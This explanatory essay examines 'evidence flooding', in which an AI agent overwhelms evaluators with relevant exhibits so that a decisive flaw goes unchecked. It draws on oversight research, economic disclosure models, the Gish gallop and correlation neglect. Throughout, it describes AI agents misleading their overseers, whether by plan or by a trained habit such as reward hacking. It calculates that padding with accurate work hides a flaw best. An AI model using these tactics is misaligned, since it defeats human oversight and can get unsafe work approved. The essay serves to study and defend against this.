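# Evidence flooding: how an AI could overwhelm human evaluators with relevant material, and how evaluation rules can respond

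## What is evidence flooding?

Evidence flooding means supplying so much relevant material that a judge cannot check or weigh it all, which makes the judge more likely to accept the work it supports. The judge, or overseer, is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept a piece of work. The submitter supplies the work and the evidence for it, and may be a company in a lawsuit, an inventor applying for a patent, or an AI system reporting on a task it has finished. Lawyers call a similar practice a document dump, in which one side produces so many documents, or such disordered ones, that the other side struggles to find what it asked for.

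Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, has run the safety tests on a new medical device. It reports that the device passed and attaches 200 exhibits consisting of test logs, calibration certificates, photographs and excerpts from technical standards. One exhibit, the log of the emergency shut-off test, is decisive, meaning that the conclusion fails if the exhibit is wrong. It is wrong, perhaps because the agent tested an earlier version of the device's software. The other 199 exhibits are accurate. The evaluator's checking budget, the number of items or hours she can spend on verification, is five exhibits. If she picks them at random, she has one chance in forty of opening the shut-off log. If all five are accurate, she will probably approve the device, which would be a false acceptance, a judge's approval of work that is wrong.

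### Why judges rely on the AI's own evidence

The evaluator could ignore the exhibits and repeat the tests herself, but fewer and fewer evaluators of AI work can do this, mostly because of cost. When AI tools raise an organisation's output, the people who review it can become the bottleneck, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026). A senior manager at a large multinational told the researchers that the firm wanted to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes the limit as a budget per action. A developer that spent its whole project budget examining one dangerous action by an AI slightly smarter than people would probably understand the action, but it may not understand it with the amount it can realistically spend on each action.

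Developers have responded by building systems that document their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, the launch page for its coding agent, says the agent cites terminal logs and test outputs so that users can trace each step, and the *o3 o4 mini codex system card addendum* says OpenAI trained it to do this. A log that users can open is better than a bare claim of success, but the record grows with the task. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) points out that targeted human review needs a manageable number of steps, and that agents' reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, are usually too long for people to review.

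People can also misjudge the evidence that does reach them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants build small Python features with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The experimenters supplied the checks and there was no flood, so the study provides a baseline in which one reassuring signal was often enough for people to accept defective code. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the underlying limit, that "a human check is only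 as strong as the layer it can observe."

Better presentation of evidence helps up to a point. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface that lays out a web agent's evidence for inspection, found that it can make verification more efficient. Some participants, though, confirmed only that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without questioning whether those steps were correct. The same paper anticipates that on longer tasks, where users expect more evidence, they will be suspicious if there is little of it. That suspicion is sensible, but it also rewards an agent for attaching more. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to agents that work for hours or days. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the empirical work on oversight it draws on predates such agents, and it treats the older studies as a guide to mechanisms, such as people's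 tendency to examine AI output more closely when verification takes less effort.

### Scalable oversight, human approval and debate

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of reliably supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues expected any solution to involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". Later work such as *LLM Wardens* (2026) counts both the volume and the complexity of AI output as part of the difficulty.

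In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on an AI assistant to gather the relevant information. The assistant made frequent mistakes, but across this task and a set of specialised exam questions, people working with it still beat their unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points. Refusing all evidence from an unreliable AI would therefore have a downside too. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that most current proposals instead depend on AI systems producing explanations or arguments for what they do.

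Developers usually make a language model helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human approval. Human raters compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output the raters would prefer, and developers then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters' preferences can follow length or persuasiveness as well as correctness. Training will then push the model towards longer or more persuasive outputs.

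AI debate is meant to help the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, up to a fixed limit, before a human picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Evidence for the method is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

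### Three conditions and four test cases

A submission counts as evidence flooding if each item is relevant enough to pass a quick look, there are more items than the judge can check, and the excess makes the judge more likely to accept the submission.

The condition about acceptance needs some care, because good evidence also raises the chance of acceptance, and ought to. What matters is whether the extra exhibits would still help the submitter if the judge could read them all. In symbols, let A(n, k) be the probability that a judge who can check k exhibits accepts a submission of n exhibits. Flooding requires that n is larger than k and that A(n, k) is larger than two other figures:

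- A(k, k), the chance of acceptance for a version cut down to the budget without dropping anything the conclusion rests on;
- A(n, n), the chance of acceptance for the full submission after a full reading.

For the medical device, both comparison figures are close to zero because a judge who properly checks the shut-off log rejects the report. A(200, 5) is close to one, and the difference is due to the volume of material.

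Cherry-picking means selecting favourable evidence and omitting the rest, and it does not require volume. An agent could run the shut-off test ten times, report only the two successes, and submit five exhibits in all. The evaluator could check every exhibit and still reach the wrong conclusion because the logs of the other eight runs are missing. The natural remedy for cherry-picking is to demand fuller disclosure, but that does not address flooding, in which the submitter already discloses too much. A submitter can also cherry-pick and flood at the same time.

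Fabricated evidence is a defect in a single item, so it can succeed even in a small file. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on the evidence files of AI agents that manage computer networks. Each of the 24 files contained one planted, visible defect of four possible types, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24 files, while a simple rule-based checker written for those four types of defect rejected them all. A false acceptance therefore does not by itself point to flooding, even when the file is large. Flooding also does not require fabrication. Every exhibit in the medical-device file could be a genuine record, including the log from the wrong software version.

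An honest but overlong report is hard to classify. If the device is safe, a full reading would also end in approval, so the extra length wastes some of the evaluator's time but doesn't change the outcome. If the device is unsafe and the agent has missed the fault, the same good-faith report can meet all three conditions, because the definition depends on the report's effect and not on the agent's motive.

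*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) contains a small example of decisive points getting lost unintentionally. AI reviewers of two agent-written papers raised the faults that human experts considered most damning, including the use of hand-picked and synthetic examples. But they listed these faults alongside many minor complaints, and the agent that received the reviews gave them all similar weight. The example shows that a reader can see the decisive point and still fail to act on it, though it was not flooding because the reviewers were not seeking the agent's approval.

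Padding a submission with irrelevant text is not evidence flooding, because it fails the relevance condition. A judge can set aside 150 pages of boilerplate at a glance and easily find the five useful exhibits. But setting material aside still takes time, and the longer a judge needs to see that an item is irrelevant, the closer padding comes to flooding.

### Two senses of "deliberate"

The question of whether an AI might flood its judge deliberately conflates two possibilities that call for different evidence. In the first, the agent works out that the evaluator can check about five exhibits and attaches 195 more, planning for her to miss the shut-off log. In the second, flooding is a habit that training selected because reports with many exhibits won approval more often than reports with few. The agent now routinely attaches 200 exhibits.

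The habit can develop without any intent. An agent's reports vary in length for many reasons. If raters approve the longer ones slightly more often, each round of training makes long reports slightly more likely, and the effect accumulates. The agent doesn't need to represent the evaluator's budget, or even the existence of an evaluator, just as moths evolved camouflage without needing any concept of a predator.

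Parts of this account have some support. Shah and colleagues suggest that tired or poorly motivated raters may fall back on a "longer is better" rule, which the reward model learns and training then exploits. The Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, and that training a model directly on such a judge's scores led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to score well without solving the task. Those experiments, which used mathematics problems with known answers, show that training selects for whatever persuades the judge. They do not show whether this includes presenting large amounts of evidence.

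For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether flooding is a plan or a habit. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers an "instinctive" bias left by training. A harmful flooding habit would qualify under that definition even if the model could not explain the reason for it. But the distinction matters a lot for predicting behaviour. An agent with a plan to hide the log would have no use for 195 extra exhibits if the evaluator had a month to read them, and under a strict page limit it might look for another way to hide the log. An agent acting from habit would probably send the same 200 exhibits even if the evaluator had a month to read them.

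### How volume helps the submitter

A large amount of evidence can hide a flaw even when all of it is accurate. In the medical device example, the evaluator makes five checks, so each exhibit the agent adds makes her less likely to open the shut-off log. She may also come away with a better opinion of the agent's care, because everything she opened was in order.

Evidence flooding can also make weak support seem stronger than it is. For example, a submission might contain no decisive exhibit but include forty summaries, charts and certificates derived from one bench test. An evaluator who treats these as forty separate confirmations commits what psychologists and economists call correlation neglect, the error of treating items with a common source as independent. Looking at more material also does not guarantee better judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation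 bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Finally, a large volume of material can exhaust an opponent. An evaluator may rely on a rival expert or a second AI to find faults, but that critic also has limited resources, and raising a point usually takes less work than answering it. Debaters use the term "Gish gallop" for raising more points than the other side has time to answer. Irving and colleagues designed AI debate with short statements and a single line of argument, which leaves less room for this tactic. These limits do not prevent a harder problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to reach a false conclusion but in which neither debater can locate the faulty step. Giving the critic more time would not necessarily solve this problem.

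## How can adding true material hide a flaw?

Simple counting shows how quickly extra exhibits reduce the medical-device evaluator's chance of opening the bad log. Suppose a submission contains n items, of which m are bad, and the judge picks k at random and recognises any bad item she opens. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. She could draw C(n, k) different samples, and C(n − m, k) of them contain no bad item, so the chance that she finds at least one is

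1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

If only one exhibit is bad, the formula reduces to k/n. With five checks, she has a 50% chance of finding it among 10 exhibits, but only a 2.5% chance among 200. To have a 50% chance with the larger file, she would have to check 100 exhibits.

Adding material hides a flaw well only if the added material is accurate. If the extra exhibits contain errors at the same rate as the original ones, the judge's chance of finding a bad exhibit hardly falls, as the table shows for a judge who makes five checks.

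| Exhibits in the file | Chance of finding a bad exhibit if only one is bad | Chance if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% |
| 50 | 10% | 42% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 41% |

An agent hides a flaw better by padding its file with careful work than with careless work, because careful work reassures the judge without adding errors that might prompt her to look further.

The formula also overstates the judge's chance of finding the flaw, because it assumes that she recognises a bad item when she sees it. If a check exposes the flaw only 40% of the time, roughly the rate at which participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed silent defects, her chance of finding it among 200 exhibits drops from 2.5% to 1%.

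### When the judge can guess which items matter

Few evaluators would pick exhibits at random. An evaluator who knows that emergency shut-offs are dangerous when they fail will look for the shut-off log. If the file has an honest index, she will find it on her first check, whether there are 10 exhibits or 10,000. But if 20 of the 200 exhibits have titles that mention the shut-off, checking five of those 20 gives her only a 25% chance of finding the log. Adding exhibits therefore helps the submitter only if they look as though they could be the decisive one.

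But guessing has two weaknesses. First, a submitter who can predict the evaluator's guesses can make sure that the exhibits she is likely to open are in good order. A random sample gives her a low chance of finding the flaw in a large file, but the submitter can't reduce that chance by rearranging the file. Second, sorting takes time. Suppose the evaluator has five hours, a full check takes one hour, and reading a title and deciding whether the exhibit might matter takes one minute. Sorting 200 exhibits would take three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves time for one full check. Sorting 300 would take all five hours.

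### Persson's model of attention manipulation

The effort of sorting through information is central to the economist Petra Persson's model in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (2017). In the model, a consumer decides whether to buy a product from a firm that must tell the truth about it. The consumer is like the judge, and the firm is like the submitter.

The buyer's payoff is the sum of the gains and losses from the product's relevant aspects, such as the fees on a bank account. Each relevant aspect is a gain of G with probability α and otherwise a loss of L. Without further information, she buys if the average α is above L/(G + L), where expected gains equal expected losses. If G and L are equal, this threshold is one half. The product also has many irrelevant aspects, which don't affect her payoff, and she cannot tell beforehand which aspects are relevant.

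Communication has two stages. In the selection stage, the seller can send cues, each of which draws the buyer's attention to one aspect. Sending and reading a cue each take a little effort, but the buyer learns from reading it whether the aspect is relevant. In the deliberation stage, she studies the aspects she has selected, up to two. Her total attention is fixed, so looking harder at one aspect leaves less for the other.

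If the buyer would refuse without learning more, the seller tries to change her mind by directing her to the aspects most likely to please her and working hard to explain them. If she would already buy, more information could only lose the sale, so the seller prefers to send no cues.

Now suppose a disclosure law requires the seller to send the cue for a relevant aspect. The seller complies but also sends cues for irrelevant aspects, so that the buyer is less likely to select the relevant one. As the cost of sending a cue approaches zero, the number of irrelevant cues grows and the buyer's expected payoff falls. Eventually the cues are no longer worth reading. If she then picks two of the N aspects at random, her chance of studying the relevant one is 2/N, which is the spot-check formula with two checks and one item to find. Persson concludes that the law can leave the buyer as uninformed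 as she would be without it.

For simplicity, the proof assumes one relevant aspect and an unlimited supply of irrelevant ones. According to Persson, the result also holds if the buyer can study only a limited number of aspects and the irrelevant ones outnumber the relevant ones by enough.

The model does not match evidence flooding exactly, because the seller's extra cues concern aspects that are irrelevant to the decision, whereas the 199 accurate exhibits in the medical-device file are relevant, though not decisive. But the buyer has to spend effort to discover that an aspect is irrelevant, so she cannot discard the extra material at a glance as she could with boilerplate. The mechanism only requires the important item to look like the others until someone examines it. An AI agent may also be close to the limit in which adding a cue takes no effort, since it can produce another chart or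 certificate in seconds.

The model also predicts that a submitter gains from flooding when the judge already leans towards approval, and from a short, well-explained case when she leans towards rejection. Submitters therefore have an incentive to flood an evaluator who approves anything in which she finds no fault.

Persson's real cases are suggestive but do not establish motive. In one, the Pew Health Group analyzed checking accounts at the ten largest US banks and found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long. None of the banks put the key fee information on a single page. Lawyers' caution could produce such documents as easily as a wish to hide the fees. In another case, Britain's Office of Fair Trading warned that credit card providers could create "noise" by increasing the quantity and complexity of information, making the real price harder to see.

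### Making the product itself more complex

Regulators can respond to sellers who hide fees among irrelevant disclosures by regulating the format of disclosures as well as their content, for example by requiring a one-page summary of fees. Persson argues that this can work against obfuscation, in which the seller makes the communication harder to follow without changing the product. It does not work against what she calls complexification, in which the seller changes the product so that there is more to understand.

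In this version of the model, the seller can divide the product's payoff into as many components as it likes, as long as the total stays the same. A landlord might replace a single monthly rent with a lower rent and separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in. A seller can also add components that cancel each other out, such as a fee and a matching discount. Every component is now relevant and the seller may describe each one clearly, but the buyer can still study only two.

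When the seller splits the payoff into more components, the buyer misses more of the relevant information, and what she does learn matters less. If a landlord divides $1,000 of charges into 100 charges of $10, a tenant who studies two of them has accounted for $20. As the cost of adding components approaches zero, the seller adds them without limit, and the buyer makes the decision she would have made with no information. Persson suggests that regulators may then have to regulate the product's design, which is much harder than regulating disclosure.

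The same distinction applies to AI work. An agent obfuscates if it buries one decisive log among 199 other exhibits, and a rule requiring decisive evidence to come first would help. It complexifies if it designs the device so that safety depends on 200 small components interacting correctly. No single exhibit is then decisive, and the evaluator would have to understand most of the file even if it were perfectly organised. Persson's work doesn't show that AI systems do this, but Persson's model explains why a rule about reports might not make the work itself easier to check.

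### Would a rational judge distrust a large file?

A sensible judge might treat excess volume as a warning. If the agent sent 200 exhibits when ten would have made its case, she could assume it was hiding something and reject the file.

Economists call the formal version of this objection the unravelling argument. Suppose everyone knows that any agent could present its case briefly. The agents with the best work will do so, so that the judge doesn't confuse them with weaker ones. The judge now knows that the best work is never in a long file, which gives the agents with the next-best work the same reason to be brief. This repeats until only the worst agents still send long files. The judge can then safely assume that any long file comes from one of them, and flooding gains the submitter nothing.

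The argument depends on the submitter knowing how good its work is. In Persson's model, the seller does not know what the buyer would conclude from studying an aspect, only that she is inclined to buy and that closer study might change her mind. It therefore has the same reason to flood whether the hidden news is good or bad. An agent might also attach 200 exhibits out of habit, for safe and unsafe devices alike. The evaluator then cannot infer anything about safety from the file's length, and rejecting long files would make her lose good work without making her more likely to catch bad work.

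A long file can also be a sign of quality. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) starts from evidence that company managers use complex disclosures sometimes to obfuscate and sometimes to inform. In its model, as *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (Bertomeu, 2023) explains, managers with middling news report simply. Managers with bad news use complex reports to obscure it, and those with very good news use them to give sophisticated investors the detail they want. An investor who sees only that a report is complex cannot tell whether the news is bad or very good.

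The model can also have more than one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour and expectations. In one, investors regard complex reports as bad news on average, so managers with good news tend to avoid them, which confirms the investors' suspicion. In another, investors regard simple reports as bad news. Bertomeu prefers a simplified version with a single equilibrium, in which simple reports are good news and investors are more sceptical of complexity. An evaluator has the same problem as these investors if thorough agents and evasive ones both send long files, because she has to know whether length is a good or bad sign among the agents she deals with.

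### What people do with complex reports

In the laboratory, researchers can remove these complications and test whether people draw the sceptical inference when it is clearly correct. For *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) recruited 294 participants to play a 30-round game. In each round, software paired participants at random, one as sender and one as receiver. The sender saw a secret number from one to ten, each equally likely, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

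Senders could not lie. They could choose only how many numbers the report contained, from 1 to 20. A one-number report showed the receiver the secret number itself. A 20-number report showed a table of computer-generated whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. Both players knew the rules and each other's incentives, and after every round they saw the secret number, the chosen length and the guess. According to the unravelling argument, every sender with a secret number above one should have chosen the one-number report.

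Senders behaved quite differently, with only 43% of their reports containing five numbers or fewer and 38% containing 15 or more. More than 72% of reports contained 15 or more numbers when the secret number was one or two, and more than 72% contained five or fewer when it was nine or ten. Senders used length mainly to hide bad news, as the sceptical judge would suspect, but they also sent long reports about a third of the time when the secret number was in the middle of the range.

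Senders gained from long reports because receivers did not discount them enough. For reports of 20 numbers, the average secret number was 3.5 and the average guess was 4.1. Some of that gap arose because the software entered a random guess for the roughly 10% of receivers who ran out of time. Receivers who answered in time overestimated by about 0.5 on average. Most receivers did reasonably well, and the median guess was correct for every secret number, so the senders' advantage came from a minority of receivers, whose errors tended to favour the senders.

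Receivers guessed too high when they had a long report in front of them, even though most seemed to realise what long reports meant. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their estimates averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2, so they were more suspicious of long reports in general than they needed to be, but not suspicious enough when judging a particular one. Only 12.6% of participants gave an estimate above the true average for their session, which was the researchers' test for naivety about complexity.

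Jin and colleagues think much of the rest was overconfidence. A receiver who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets seven ought to suspect a slip, because senders with a seven usually send short reports, but one who trusts her arithmetic will answer seven anyway. Of the 160 participants who also took an arithmetic test, 34% believed they had answered more questions correctly than they had. When the researchers simulated receivers' guesses and added only naivety, at the rate they had measured, the simulated receivers still underestimated the middle numbers, which the real ones had overestimated. Adding overconfidence produced overestimates and fitted the data much better.

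A smaller follow-up gave this explanation some support. Researchers told 70 participants how likely each answer was, based on the actual frequencies behind long reports, and then had them do similar sums. The participants still overestimated the lowest numbers. Their errors were somewhat smaller than those in the game, but the sample was too small to show whether knowing the frequencies had helped.

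Practice did not solve the problem either. Receivers' average error on long reports fell from 1.3 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, but senders learned too. Senders with a secret number of one increased their average report length from 14.5 to 16, while those with a ten cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. Jin and colleagues contrast this with their earlier work on senders who could stay silent, in which repeated feedback did push people towards the unravelling prediction. People seem to learn to distrust missing information more readily than information that is hard to process.

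The game resembles complexification more than a buried shut-off log, because every number in the table counts and a receiver who adds them correctly always gets the right answer. The participants were no older than 25 and played for small sums, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how professional evaluators would perform. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that judges will protect themselves once they know that submitters use volume strategically. An evaluator can believe that large files are suspicious and still approve a particular one because she opened five exhibits and trusts what she saw.

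### When several submitters compete

A judge can't rely on competition between submitters to discipline them, because Persson finds that competition can make matters worse. In another version of her model, many sellers compete for the attention of a buyer who has time to study only two products. When sending a cue is fairly expensive, only sellers with attractive products send one, and the buyer can pick any two at random and do well. As the cost falls, sellers with less attractive products join in, and she has to spend resources screening them. Eventually there are so many that screening is futile, and she goes back to picking at random, now mostly from poor products. This happens because each seller ignores the burden its own cue adds, even though none is trying to confuse her. If sellers must invest to make good products, they also stop investing, since the buyer can no longer find those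 products.

Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two senders each offer a product that is either good or bad, and the receiver must choose one. Each sender decides how much information to provide about its own product. The receiver then decides how much of that information to use, which takes more attention the further her beliefs move from where they started. Jain and Whitmeyer show that both senders may provide full information, which is at least as much as the receiver would choose if she controlled the disclosures herself.

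When a receiver chooses between two products, information about one can substitute for information about the other. If studying them takes enough effort, she studies only one. Suppose that, before reading anything, she thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. At one level of effort in the model, she studies the first product until she considers it either 75% or 25% likely to be good. At 75% she takes it, and at 25% she takes the rival product without examining it. If the first sender withholds information, she can study the rival instead and make an equally good choice, so the sender gains nothing by withholding.

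Whether full disclosure by both senders is an equilibrium depends on two quantities. Let c be the effort of attention per unit of average squared change in the receiver's belief, and let μ be her initial probability that a product is good. Full disclosure is an equilibrium only if c is greater than 1/2 and μ lies between 1/(4c) and 1 − 1/(4c). With c equal to 1, μ must be between 25% and 75%, and the range widens as c rises. If attention takes no effort, full disclosure is not an equilibrium, because the receiver would use everything she was given and a sender could gain by holding a little back. The initial probabilities for the two products can differ, but not by too much.

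Even when the condition holds, full disclosure is only one possible outcome. Jain and Whitmeyer show that another equilibrium always exists, in which neither sender reveals anything and the receiver chooses not to look. A single sender facing the same kind of receiver limits what she can learn. The full-disclosure result also requires that the receiver have no attractive alternative to the two products, whereas a safety evaluator can usually reject both submissions.

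The researchers' most important assumption for evidence flooding is that ignoring material takes no effort. In their example, a doctor is choosing between two drugs, and her effort depends on how much of the research she reads, not on how much the companies publish. In an extension, the researchers let the effort of learning depend on what the sender provides, but they assume that more informative disclosure never makes learning harder. A flood violates this assumption because the full record contains more information than a short extract but is harder to learn from.

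This difference largely explains why the two models reach opposite conclusions. Persson's buyer must spend effort to find out which cues matter, while Jain and Whitmeyer's receiver can go directly to the information she wants. An evaluator with reports from two competing agents could benefit from the rivalry if each report let her find the decisive tests quickly. If both agents attach 200 unsorted exhibits, the second report only gives her another file she cannot search.

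## Why do many weak arguments persuade?

Submitting many arguments can help a submitter even when the evaluator overlooks none of them. An evaluator may read every argument, notice that most are weak, and still conclude that so many must together make a strong case. Debaters exploited this long before anyone used AI, and the best-known name for the tactic, the "Gish gallop", comes from disputes over evolution.

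### The Gish gallop

Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, debated scientists in front of live audiences. *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) puts the number of these debates at well over 300. Eugenie Scott, who directed the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), named the "Gish Gallop" after him. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) describes debates in which the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than the scientist has time to correct. The tactic doesn't require errors. According to NCSE, when a newspaper asked Scott to define it in 2023, she said the information could be "accurate or not". NCSE also recounts that the biologist Kenneth Miller used the tactic against Gish in a 1982 debate.

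The gallop works because a point usually takes less time to make than to answer. In Scott's example, a creationist needs only one sentence to say that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has admitted that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was questioning the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a famous name doesn't settle a scientific question. Many listeners also need some basic biology before they can follow the answer.

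Suppose a point takes 30 seconds to make and three minutes to answer. In 45 minutes, one speaker can make 90 points, and an opponent with the same amount of time can answer 15. If both get twice as long, the opponent still answers only one point in six, and the number of unanswered points rises from 75 to 150.

If the opponent picked the 15 points at random and showed that all of them were wrong, most of the other 75 are probably wrong too. Scott found that audiences reason differently. They accept that the creationist was mistaken about radiometric dating, then say "yeah, but" and ask why the scientist didn't answer the question about polonium halos. An evaluator makes the same mistake if she checks five exhibits, finds them all faulty, and is still reassured by the other 195.

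Scott's remedy was to debate a few narrow topics. One side speaks for ten minutes on a topic, the other replies for five, and the first speaker gets two more minutes. The sides swap roles for the next topic. Shorter speeches alone would help little, because at the rates above a ten-minute speech still contains 20 points and a five-minute reply answers one or two. The limit on topics probably matters more, because a speaker soon runs out of separate points about intermediate fossils, and one good explanation can answer several of them. Scott was also happy to appear on radio, where she could interrupt and press her opponent on a single claim.

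According to Scott, the Institute for Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone proposed the narrower format. She took this as a sign that the format would work. Her account draws on long experience, but she was on one side of the dispute and did not measure audiences' opinions before and after debates.

### Spreading in competitive debate

Student debaters use a tactic called spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading". They talk extremely fast to make more arguments than the other team can answer. The practice began in American policy debate and dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s.

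Spreading helps teams win these debates because judges often treat an unanswered argument as conceded. An argument's value then depends much more on whether the other team gets to it than on its quality. A team with time to answer six arguments can deal with four strong ones, but if its rivals make twelve weak ones instead, six go unanswered and count in full. The other team's best response is to speed up too, so both sides can end up talking at a pace that neither would have chosen.

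A judge could remove most of this advantage by asking how far each argument supports the conclusion, whether or not anyone answered it. She would then have to assess the arguments herself, which is harder than noting which ones the other team missed and leaves more room for her own opinions. Some debaters also defend spreading, saying it lets them explore a subject in more depth. Organisers who dislike it have mostly regulated delivery. They introduced public forum debate in the early 2000s to slow speakers down, and a format from 2016 explicitly requires a conversational pace.

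Any evaluation of AI work that accepts every claim nobody refutes before the deadline would create the same incentive, because each additional claim, however weak, might go unanswered and be accepted. People listening to a Gish gallop informally apply a similar rule when they hold the unanswered points against the scientist.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, the person thinks through the merits of the case. On the peripheral route, she relies on a simple cue, such as the number of arguments or the speaker's attractiveness or expertise. Chaiken (1980) had similarly proposed that people can accept a message's conclusion without first weighing its arguments.

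In experiments published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments in a message and how much the issue mattered to the reader. Readers with little at stake, who seemed to rely on rules of thumb, agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three, as Wood, Kallgren and Priesler report in *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). Readers with a personal stake responded more to the quality of the arguments.

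The number of arguments is one of several cues that people can use in place of quality. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), undergraduates read a strong or a weak case for a position they disagreed with, from an expert or non-expert source. The strength of the case mattered most to the involved students, and the source's expertise mattered most to the uninvolved ones.

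Many weak arguments may persuade even professional evaluators who care about getting the answer right. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a reader needs both the motivation and the ability to examine a message, and a highly motivated reader who lacks the ability may have to fall back on simple cues. An evaluator deciding whether a medical device is safe has every reason to care about the answer, but cannot examine all the evidence if there are 200 exhibits and time to check only five. This conclusion about evaluators is an inference from the theory. The experiments compared nine arguments with three, and did not test what readers do with more material than they can examine.

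The theory also predicts that opinions based on cues fade sooner than opinions based on careful thought, but this offers little protection if the evaluator signs the approval before the opinion fades.

Weak arguments can backfire when the reader is paying attention. In a later experiment about a proposal for compulsory final-year exams, researchers varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately and found that adding weak arguments could make a strong case less persuasive. Earlier studies had disagreed on this. If the finding holds generally, whether padding helps or hurts a good case depends on how closely the judge reads it.

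Some psychologists do not accept that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people treat cues and arguments alike as evidence for a conclusion. Flooding could still work on their account, because a judge short of time will tend to rely on evidence that is easy to use, such as the number of arguments.

### When ten items are really one

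Counting arguments can be reasonable. If ten engineers inspect a device separately and all find it safe, their agreement is much better evidence than one inspection. But when arguments share a source, a judge who counts them without accounting for this will be misled, an error called correlation neglect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds, thinking the device as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each new item multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that item if the device is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the device is unsafe. An item with a ratio of two doubles the odds. If she receives ten such items and they are independent, the odds become

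2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

and she should be 99.9% sure that the device is safe.

Now suppose that all ten items rest on one study. The file contains the study, a summary, two charts, a slide deck and five reports that cite it. Once the evaluator has accounted for the study's result, the other nine items add no evidence, because the agent could have produced them from that result whether or not the device was safe. Each of the nine has a likelihood ratio of one, so the correct odds are 2 to 1. The table shows the correct answer for ten items resting on different numbers of studies, assuming that further items from the same study add nothing.

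| Independent studies behind the ten items | Correct odds that the device is safe | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The evaluator can still end up overconfident if she spots only some of the copies. If she correctly dismisses five of the ten items as copies but counts the other five as separate studies, she arrives at odds of 32 to 1 when they should still be 2 to 1. She would also be wrong to ignore every related item. A second laboratory's reanalysis of the same data could rule out an arithmetic error, so it deserves some weight, though less than a new study.

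*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) calculates how far a submitter could exploit this error. The paper cites several laboratory experiments in which people neglected correlation, and research linking the habit to political views. In its model, a sender designs a set of signals about the state of the world. The receiver knows exactly how reliable each signal is on its own but believes that they are all independent, so she combines them by multiplication, as in the example above.

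The main theorem is that a sender can bring this receiver as close as it likes to any belief, with a probability that approaches one as the number of signals it has grows. The sender can choose a different belief for each state, so it can make the receiver think the device is safe when it is unsafe and unsafe when it is safe.

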